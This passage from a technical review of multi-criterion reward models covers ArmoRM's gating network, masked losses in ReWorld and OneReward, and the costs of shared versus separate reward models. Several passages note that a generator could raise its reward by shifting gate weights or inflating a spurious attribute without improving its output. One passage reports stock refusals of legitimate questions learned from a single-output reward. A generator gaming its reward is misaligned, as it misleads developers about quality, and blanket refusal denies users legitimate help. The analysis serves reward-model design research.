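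Five of the 19 attributes, including code readability and code style, come from a dataset of programming answers. The trained model scores every attribute for every response, so it predicts code readability even for a poem. Poems have no code ratings, so the masked loss never corrected these predictions. They are extrapolations that may vary from one poem to another. Masking the loss therefore does not remove the need for a mask in the generator's reward. By contrast, the penalty that Hwang and colleagues used for their robot arm trains the reward to stay the same when irrelevant inputs change.

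Wang and colleagues trained a language model with the plain average of all 19 predictions as its reward. The language model's score on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, rose from 59.4 to 74.8, compared with 71.5 when ArmoRM supplied the reward. The programming attributes evidently did not prevent learning. They may have served as extra measures of general quality, since a reward model trained on programming ratings only for code could still score well-organised text higher. The experiment did not test leaving these attributes out for requests unrelated to programming.

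### Weights learned from preferences

ArmoRM has a partial remedy for inapplicable attributes: the small network mentioned earlier, called a gate, which sets the weights from the prompt. The reward for response y to prompt x is

R = Σ gₖ(x) r′ₖ(x, y)

where the weights gₖ are never negative and add up to 1. The developers first trained the attribute scores, then froze them and trained the gate on ten datasets of paired responses, so that the preferred response in each pair would get the higher reward. Nobody labelled which attributes apply to which prompts. The gate learned a soft mask from the preferences.

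The scores r′ₖ include a correction for length. Scores on most attributes were higher for longer responses, and a gate without negative weights cannot cancel a shared bias. The developers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each attribute's score, choosing the multiple so that the result no longer correlated with verbosity on UltraFeedback.

In 2024, ArmoRM scored 89.0 on the first version of RewardBench, almost level with a model more than 40 times its size. An ordinary preference model with the same base scored 83.6. The gain came mostly from reasoning and difficult chat questions, while the score on easier chat fell slightly. The developers did not report results for a version with fixed weights, so it is unknown how much of the gain came from the gate. Newer reward models of similar size do much better. In Wang and colleagues' comparison across six scores, ArmoRM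 averages 62.3, while the best 8-billion-parameter model averages 76.9.

The gate can suppress code readability on a request for a poem. Because it reads only the prompt, all responses to that prompt get the same weights. But it has several limits:

- Its weights never reach exactly zero, so a suppressed attribute can still break ties.
- It cannot respond to the output. If a warning is relevant only when a response gives medical advice, the gate has to choose one weight for responses with and without advice.
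- It learns which attributes predict preferences, which is not the same as which ones apply. Suppose both responses in every training pair about cooking were safe. Safety would not help to predict the preferred response, so training would tend to lower its weight on cooking prompts. A generator could later give dangerous advice about canning food and lose little reward.

An irrelevant attribute can also keep a large weight if its scores happen to match people's preferences. This weight may help rank the responses in the training data, but a generator could exploit it by raising its score on that attribute without improving its responses.

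*Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (2024) later modified this design. It keeps a gate that takes only the prompt as input but applies the gate's weights to a range of possible scores for each attribute instead of a single score. According to the paper, the method would also work with fixed weights.

*MJ-VIDEO* (2025) makes the weights depend on the output. Its reward model for generated video has five broad aspects and 28 criteria, with a gate at each level that takes both the instruction and the video as input. Such a gate could reduce the weight of hand anatomy when no hands appear. But it can also give different weights to two videos for the same prompt, which brings back the incentive to avoid difficult content. If two videos both score 0.9 on one criterion and 0.4 on another, equal weights give 0.65, while weights of 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.85. A generator could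 therefore raise its reward by shifting the gate's weights, without improving the video.

Learned weights can also reach exactly zero. *Evolutionary Soups* (2026) replaces softmax with α-entmax, which can assign weights of exactly 0 or 1. The paper uses it to merge specialised language models, not to weight criteria in a reward. In ArmoRM, α-entmax would completely remove the influence of an attribute the gate suppressed, even if the gate suppressed it by mistake.

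Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, examined which parts of ArmoRM's network contributed most to the reward. These parts differed more between kinds of prompt than in a reward model with a single score. On average, two of the four kinds tested shared about seven of their top ten parts, compared with about nine in the single-score model. Nadaf suggests that this reflects ArmoRM's design, but by default his software represents ArmoRM by the plain average of its 19 attributes, which leaves out the gate. His tests for biases towards length, confidence and formatting used only two or three pairs of responses each, too few to establish whether ArmoRM has them.

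Wang and colleagues' model replaces the gate with a plain average, yet its mean score is higher than ArmoRM's (66.2 against 62.3), although ArmoRM is slightly ahead on RewardBench v2. This suggests that a reward model can do well without a gate. The comparison does not isolate the gate's effect, because the two models also predict the attributes differently.

### When two outputs are too similar to compare

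Even when a criterion applies, its rating can be a poor guide for training. *ReWorld* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a reward model for generated videos of robots. The model gives separate scores for physical realism, natural robot motion, task completion and visual quality. It learns from pairs of videos that GPT-4o has scored from 1 to 6 on each criterion.

For each pair, the training error is

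L = Σ Wₖ Mₖ · [−log σ(Rₖ(A) − Rₖ(B))]

where A is the video with the higher rating and Rₖ is the reward model's score on criterion k. The mask Mₖ is 1 only if GPT-4o's scores for the two videos differ by more than a set margin on that criterion. The weight Wₖ grows with the difference.

The term in brackets is the same pairwise loss used to train ImageReward. It always pushes one video's score above the other's, so it cannot represent a tie. Suppose video A shows a robot lifting a cup and video B shows the robot's hand passing through the cup, but both are equally sharp. If training treated A as the winner on every criterion, the visual quality score would start to reflect physical plausibility.

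| Criterion | Video A | Video B | Difference | Mask if the margin is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical realism | 5 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Robot motion | 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Task completion | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Visual quality | 5 | 5 | 0 | 0 |

The weight already removes exact ties, because a difference of zero gives a weight of zero. The mask also removes small differences, such as the single point for robot motion, which may come from inconsistency in GPT-4o's scoring. This means the reward model gets no training signal from real but slight improvements.

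Peng and colleagues also chose most of their 235,000 pairs so that the videos differed clearly on one criterion and by at most half a point on the others. GPT-4o gave whole-number scores, so in practice the two videos' scores on the other criteria had to be equal. These pairs count double.

A second part of the loss keeps the four scores on similar scales by comparing their weighted totals. The full reward model agreed with five experts 85.3 per cent of the time on pairs drawn from 300 videos they had annotated. Agreement fell to 65.4 per cent without the part of the loss that trains each criterion separately. Removing that part took out the separate comparisons and their weights as well as the mask, so the mask may account for little of the drop.

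This third reason to mask differs from a missing label and from irrelevance. Both videos have a rating for visual quality, and visual quality matters in every robot video. The mask is 0 only because this pair gives little reliable evidence about which video looks better, and the mask for the same criterion may be 1 in the next pair. Visual quality should therefore stay in the generator's reward. When Peng and colleagues later trained a video generator, they scored every video on all four criteria and added the scores with fixed weights.

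## One reward model or several

Even with a correct mask, a developer has to decide how many reward models to use. A single model can score every output on every criterion, or only on the criteria that apply to the request. Or the developer can train a separate model for each task or criterion and send each output to the relevant ones.

Separate models do not always remove the need for a mask. If the software sends a picture of a cleared table to a model trained only on text alignment, that model will still return a score. The software therefore needs a mask to decide which models to call. A masked single model and a set of separate models can count the same criteria and differ only in whether those criteria share a network.

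### One model with a list of criteria for each task

OneReward, the reward model behind the ByteDance editor, answers only the questions that apply. It covers three tasks: image fill, object removal and image extension, which continues a picture beyond its borders. It has five criteria:

- Text alignment: the new content matches the user's description.
- Consistency: the edited region blends with its surroundings in colour, texture and lighting.
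- Structure: shapes and perspective fit the original scene.
- Aesthetics: the picture looks good overall.
- Removal quality: the object is gone and the gap is cleanly filled.

Object removal uses only removal quality, while fill and extension use the other four.

To collect training data, Gong and colleagues generated four candidate images for each input. They varied settings such as the number of denoising steps so that some candidates were clearly better than others. For each of the task's criteria, annotators chose the best and worst candidates, which formed one training pair. They skipped a criterion if the candidates hardly differed on it. The same image could be the best on text alignment and the worst on consistency, so annotators didn't have to decide which criterion mattered more.

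The team then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-VL, a vision-language model with 7 billion parameters, on these pairs. In each query, they named the task and the criterion and asked whether the first image was better than the second. They included the user's description only when the criterion was text alignment, so that the other judgements would depend on the pictures alone. They showed the model each pair in both orders, with "yes" as the right answer in one and "no" in the other.

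The next table shows how often the trained model picked the image annotators preferred. A dash marks a combination the system never uses.

| Task | Text alignment | Consistency | Structure | Aesthetics | Removal quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 83.8% | 74.2% | 74.6% | 72.1% | – |
| Extension | 80.4% | 72.5% | 74.3% | 71.1% | – |
| Removal | – | – | – | – | 84.9% |

Guessing would score 50 per cent. Annotators picked the best and worst of four candidates, so the two images in each pair should differ more clearly than two random images would. The reward model is probably less accurate early in the editor's training, when it compares two images of similar quality.

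Each training step applies the mask in a simple loop:

1. Choose a task, with a probability of 50 per cent for fill and 25 per cent each for extension and removal, and take an example of it.
2. Make one image with a frozen copy of the original editor and another with the editor in training.
3. For each criterion on the task's list, ask the reward model whether the new image is better than the frozen copy's image.
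4. Average the resulting losses and update the editor.

The software evaluates only the criteria on the list, so it has no missing scores to fill. It also keeps a moving average of the editor's weights, so three versions of the editor are in memory at once. In one variant, the moving average also replaces the frozen copy, which saves the memory needed for one editor and makes the comparison harder as training progresses.

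Later shared reward models also change their criteria with the task. In *Think Before You Score*, Bai, Tang and colleagues (2026) trained one model to score both image generation and editing. It always uses prompt alignment and visual quality as criteria. The third is aesthetics for generation and consistency with the source image for editing, since a picture generated from text alone has no source image. Before scoring each image, the model writes yes/no checks for it within these criteria.

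*PosterOmni* (2026) describes a reward model for posters that receives a task label and the full prompt but gives one overall judgement. When its developers left out the prompt, the model favoured attractive posters that did not match the instructions. OneReward can safely leave the prompt out of its aesthetics query because a separate query covers text alignment.

### How well the ByteDance editor did

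Forty people rated edits from the trained editor and from commercial products. The usability rate is the share of edits that they judged acceptable.

| Task | Test images | ByteDance editor | Best competitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fill | 130 | 69.0% | 52.1% (Higgsfield) |
| Extension with a description | 100 | 64.7% | 63.1% (Ideogram) |
| Extension without a description | 100 | 87.5% | 73.7% (Ideogram) |
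| Removal | 100 | 82.2% | 74.0% (Adobe Photoshop) |

The lead is large except for extension with a description, where it is 1.6 points on 100 images and could easily be chance. For removal, raters also judged whether each tool had removed the object without leaving unwanted content. The editor succeeded 86.3 per cent of the time and Photoshop 83.2 per cent. The removal result matters because the same editor also learned to add objects in fill, and the two tasks could have interfered with each other.

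The competitors differ from the ByteDance editor in architecture and training data as well as rewards, so comparing the editor with its own starting model is more informative. The trained version was rated more favourably on every task. But Gong and colleagues didn't train a version that scored every task on all five criteria, or one with separate reward models. Their results therefore show that a single masked reward model can train a strong editor for several tasks, but not that the mask caused the gain. They also mention that rewards fluctuated more in multi-task than in single-task training, but give no figures for the single-task runs.

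A mask can also drop a criterion that users care about, and the ratings suggest this may have happened with object removal. The paper's introduction lists texture consistency as a requirement of removal, but the removal reward has no separate consistency criterion. The editor had the highest texture consistency of all the products tested on fill and both kinds of extension, where the reward included consistency, but the lowest on removal, at 3.87 out of 5 compared with 4.04 for Ideogram. This evidence is only suggestive, because the removal reward also leaves out structure and the editor still scored highest on it.

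A list of criteria for each task is also too coarse for image extension, because not every user describes what should appear beyond the border. Text alignment applies only if there is a description, but the task's list includes it for every extension.

*Learning What Matters* (2026) more directly compares scoring every criterion with scoring only those that apply. Its reward model scores answers to questions about images on up to 21 criteria, and a gate selects the relevant ones based on the instruction. Trained on the same 200,000 examples, the gated model judged answers more accurately than a version without the gate. Accuracy was highest with three active criteria and fell as the gate admitted more. This supports masking within a single reward model, although the experiment measured the reward model's accuracy and not the quality of a generator trained with it. Ban and colleagues did train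 generators with and without masking, but they masked only part of the reward.

### What each arrangement costs

Three tasks and five criteria make 15 combinations, of which OneReward uses nine. Fill and extension each need four scores and removal needs one, so at the paper's sampling rates the average number of scores per image is

0.50 × 4 + 0.25 × 4 + 0.25 × 1 = 3.25

Scoring every image on all five criteria would take 5 scores per image, so the mask reduces the scoring by 35 per cent. The reduction depends on the mix of tasks. If half the examples were removals and half were fills, the average would fall to 2.5 scores per image.

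| Arrangement | Reward models to train and host | Scores per image |
|---|---|---|
| One model, all criteria | 1 | 5 |
| One model, applicable criteria only | 1 | 3.25 |
| One model per task | 3 | 3.25 |
| One model per criterion | 5 | 3.25 |
| One model per combination in use | 9 | 3.25 |

Separate models need no more scoring than a masked shared model if the software calls only the relevant ones. The extra work is in training, storing and tuning them. The 35 per cent saving applies only to scoring. Each training step still has to generate two images, so the percentage saved over the whole run is smaller.

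Memory is the most obvious problem with nine models. At the usual 16-bit precision, the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take about 14 gigabytes, so nine would need about 126. Training that follows the reward model's gradient needs more memory to compute that gradient. *Diffusion-DRF* (2026) reports a peak of 75 gigabytes on each 80-gigabyte GPU when training a video generator through a single 7-billion-parameter reward model. A second model of that size would not fit in the remaining 5 gigabytes unless the developer split it across several GPUs. Group-relative training needs only the scores, so the reward models can run on other machines.

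Adapters considerably reduce the resources this requires. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes a large model's behaviour, so several specialised reward models can share one copy of the large model. *PARM* (Lin, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compares three separately trained adapters, for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, with one shared adapter. Its reward models guide a language model as it writes, without retraining it.

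| | Three separate adapters | One shared adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable parameters | 4.59 million | 1.53 million |
| Time to generate 512 tokens | 48.4 seconds | 39.0 seconds |
| Quality and range of trade-offs reached (hypervolume) | 44.4 | 82.1 |

Both versions use a base model with 1.1 billion parameters, so even three adapters add less than half a per cent to its size. The shared adapter replaced three reward models with one but cut the time by only about a fifth, because the language model it guides also takes time.

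The shared adapter also gave better results. It takes the user's preferred balance between the criteria as an input and learns to handle conflicts between them, whereas the separate adapters learn independently and their outputs are added together. In a related test with two criteria, the shared design worked best when only some of its weights changed with the balance. Making all of them depend on it lowered the hypervolume from 113.4 to 104.4. These results come from guiding a model as it writes, so they may not carry over to training a generator.

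The mask also reduces annotation work. If each task had the same number of image sets, annotators using OneReward's lists would choose a best and a worst image 9 times for every 15 they would if they judged every task on all criteria. The saving is the same whether the developer trains one reward model or nine, since both could learn from the same pairs.

The effort of tuning is harder to estimate. Gong and colleagues call separate models for each combination "computationally expensive and difficult to tune", but give no measurements. One likely reason for the difficulty is that separately trained models often score on different scales, so the developer has to find weights that balance them. In OneReward, every score is a probability, so all the criteria have the same range, although some may still have more influence than others.

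### Reasons to train separate models

Separate reward models let developers collect different data for each criterion. *WanSong v1.0 Technical Report* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a song generator from Alibaba with reward models for musicality, lyric accuracy and prompt alignment. For each criterion, the team chose suitable prompts, generated songs from them and had people compare the results. They then trained each reward model on these comparisons with the same pairwise loss as ImageReward.

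Collecting data this way can partly replace a mask. Lyric accuracy has no meaning for an instrumental piece, so a developer who chooses prompts for that criterion can leave such pieces out. The lyric model would still need a mask if the generator later produced instrumental music during training. Choosing prompts separately also adds listening time, because annotators who compare two songs for musicality do not rate the same songs for lyric accuracy. WanSong's songs can last five minutes, so comparing two of them takes much longer than comparing two pictures.

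The finished generator mispronounced 7.4 per cent of the sounds in its lyrics, compared with 9.9 per cent for the best competitor, Suno V5.5. It scored 5.49 out of 10 on the team's own musicality measure, and Suno V5.5 scored 4.31. The two systems scored much closer together on two public song benchmarks, but the team argues that the scoring models behind those benchmarks learned from too few songs to be reliable. The team's measure comes from a model trained on 80,000 human-rated songs, and it may favour their generator if the musicality reward drew on similar ratings. Chen and colleagues did not compare their three reward models with a shared one, so WanSong shows that separate models can work but not that they work better.

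Criteria can also need different inputs. *Seedance 1.0* (2025) trains its video generator with three reward models. A vision-language model covers basic requirements such as matching the prompt and keeping objects stable, another model assesses motion, and a third judges aesthetics from key frames alone. The paper argues that a video's beauty depends mainly on these frames. A model that judges still frames can build on existing work on images, but it could not judge motion.

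Separate reward models are also easier to update, because each can be retrained independently. Suppose users complain about smears left by object removal, and the developer collects new comparisons to fix them. If removal has its own model, the developer retrains only that one. Retraining a shared model could also change the scores for aesthetics or text alignment, so the developer would have to test all nine combinations again.

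The main worry about sharing a reward model is interference, in which learning one criterion makes the model worse at another. This worry led Meta to train separate reward models for helpfulness and safety for the language model *Llama 2* (2023), because the two aims sometimes conflict. Each model still learned partly from the other's examples, and helpfulness data made up about 10 per cent of the safety model's training mix.

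Tanwar and Atanasova (2026), in *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, measured interference between the same two aims. They trained 54 reward models from small language models, a third on helpfulness, a third on harmlessness and a third on both. On 17 helpfulness tests, the mixed models averaged 50.3 per cent, only a point below the helpfulness specialists. Mixing reduced performance more clearly on safety. The harmlessness specialists were correct 95.8 per cent of the time when the right choice was to refuse a dangerous request. Of the judgements that at least one specialist got right, the mixed models got only 43 per cent right.

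However, the mixed models received only a prompt and a response, without being told which criterion to judge, so a single score had to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness. OneReward's query names the criterion, so the same picture can score high on one criterion and low on another. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against combining criteria into a single score than against using one network for several criteria.

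Sharing a network could still cause some interference. Tanwar and Atanasova found that nearly half of the neurons most active for helpfulness and for harmlessness were the same. When they copied these neurons' activity from a helpfulness specialist or a harmlessness specialist into a mixed model, its judgements moved in opposite directions. Naming the criterion may help a network separate the two aims, but they did not test this.

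Developers can also share most of the network and separate only the outputs. *Pragma-VL* (2026) compared such designs for a model that answers questions about images. A reward model with parallel outputs for helpfulness and harmlessness led to much better training than one with a single output, which taught the model to give stock refusals to harmful and legitimate questions alike. In Peng and colleagues' robot video model, the four outputs also draw on different levels of the network, because physical realism depends on fine detail, while task completion depends on the meaning of the scene.

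### Reasons to share one model

A shared model can use what it learns from one task to judge another. *Unified Reward Model for Multimodal Understanding and Generation* (Wang, Zang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with UnifiedReward, a 7-billion-parameter model that judges generated images, generated videos, answers about images and answers about videos. The researchers combined existing datasets into one of about 236,000 examples and compared the shared model with models that each learned only one of the four tasks.

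The shared model has more data and so trains for more steps, which would favour it in a simple comparison. The team therefore also trained specialists for the same number of steps by repeating their examples. The table shows each model's accuracy in per cent.

| Material to judge | Before training | Specialist | Specialist with matched steps | Shared model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers about images | 29.6 | 47.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 |
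| Answers about videos | 48.2 | 74.2 | 75.5 | 84.0 |
| Generated images | 53.2 | 64.0 | 65.0 | 70.9 |
| Generated videos | 50.2 | 62.4 | 63.1 | 79.3 |

(The paper attributes the last row to the benchmark GenAI-Bench, but the figures match its earlier results for a different one, VideoGen-RewardBench.)

Extra training steps raised the specialists' accuracy by at most 1.6 points, while the shared model was 5.9 to 17.1 points more accurate than the matched specialists. The four matched specialists together also take four times as many training steps as the shared model, so the comparison favored them in compute.

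Each specialist model trained several times over on its own 50,000 to 69,000 examples, while the shared model trained on a much wider variety. The experiment therefore can't separate the benefit of sharing a network from the benefit of varied data. A developer could give specialists some of that variety by training one model on everything first and then fine-tuning a copy for each task, but the team did not test this.

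Tests across tasks support the idea that judging skills transfer. A specialist trained only to judge answers about images reached 61.8 per cent on judging generated images, compared with 64.0 per cent for the specialist in that task.

UnifiedReward also shows that a shared model can get worse at one task when the others have more training examples. Wang and colleagues trained one version on 10,000 examples of each of four tasks, and another on 10,000 examples of generated videos and 30,000 of each other task. In the second version, accuracy on generated videos fell from 71.5 to 69.8 per cent, while accuracy on generated images rose from 62.1 to 66.0. With 30,000 examples of every task, accuracy on generated videos rose to 72.9 per cent. In OneReward, removal is only one of the nine combinations, so a developer using a similar design should check that removal has enough examples.

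A gain in a reward model's accuracy does not necessarily produce an equally large gain in the generator. Wang and colleagues used the shared model and an image-only specialist to choose training pairs for SDXL, an image generator. They then trained SDXL with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which learns from preferred and rejected images without calculating a reward during training. They scored the results with three older reward models.

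| Source of the training pairs | PickScore | HPSv2 | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original SDXL) | 57.8 | 32.6 | 0.84 |
| Image-only specialist | 66.1 | 33.5 | 1.04 |
| Shared model | 68.3 | 34.5 | 1.09 |

The specialist achieved about 80 per cent of the shared model's improvement on PickScore and ImageReward, and 46 per cent on HPSv2. These are automatic scores, so people may not notice the difference. A developer who needs only an image generator might reasonably settle for the specialist.

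Jang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself*, found that one network can predict preferences on each criterion about as accurately as specialists trained on one criterion each, when its input distinguishes the criteria. They trained image generators with DPO, which teaches a generator to make preferred images more probable and so turns it into a kind of reward model. For each training pair, their generator receives a list that states whether the first image wins, loses or ties on each criterion. An image can therefore count as better on aesthetics and worse on text alignment in the same step.

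Their method randomly removes criteria during training, as *Rubric Dropout* does, but it does so by marking them as ties, and its aim is to stop an easy criterion from crowding out a harder one.

### One generator for several objectives

Sharing a generator is a separate decision from sharing a reward model. In *PromptRL*, Wang and colleagues trained one generator on three objectives, GenEval, legible text (OCR) and PickScore, but kept a separate scorer for each. The software uses each prompt's tag to select its scorer and normalises rewards only among images with the same tag, so each image needs one score instead of three.

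The team compared this generator with three specialists, each trained on one objective.

| Training | GenEval | OCR | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialist generators | 0.97 | 0.98 | 24.05 |
| One jointly trained generator | 0.93 | 0.96 | 23.94 |

The joint generator did slightly worse than the specialists on every objective, but a user gets all three abilities from one model. The starting model, FLUX.1-dev, scores 0.66 on GenEval, so joint training kept most of the improvement. The gap may come from less training on each objective rather than from conflict between them. If the joint run used as many images in total as each specialist's run, each objective had only about a third as much training.

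Both cases used the same scorers, so the comparison is between one generator and three, not between one reward model and three. It shows that one generator can be trained on several objectives using a strict mask, with one active criterion per prompt, with a modest loss in performance.

Other developers consider that drawback too serious. *Exploring the Performance Frontier of Compact Unified Image Generation Models* (2026) reports that some tasks did not reach their best performance when one generator trained on a mixture of tasks. Its developers gave each task its own rewards and trained several generators in parallel: one for text-to-image generation, one for general editing and several for specific kinds of editing. This separates both the rewards and the weight updates of different tasks. A mask separates only the rewards, so two tasks can still push the same generator's weights in opposite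 directions even when the masking is perfect.

### The missing comparison

No published study appears to have compared a masked shared reward model with separate reward models under equal compute. UnifiedReward comes closest, but its specialist models were trained on less varied data, and it did not test how inapplicable criteria affect training.

A fair test could train one shared reward model and nine separate ones on OneReward's nine sets of annotated pairs, with the same total compute for each arrangement. Each arrangement would then train a copy of the same editor for the same number of steps, and people would rate the edits without knowing which reward was used. An extra run in which the shared model scores all 15 combinations would measure the effect of the mask. For that run, annotators would also have to compare images on the six combinations that OneReward leaves out, because otherwise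 a poor result might only reflect the reward model's lack of training on them.
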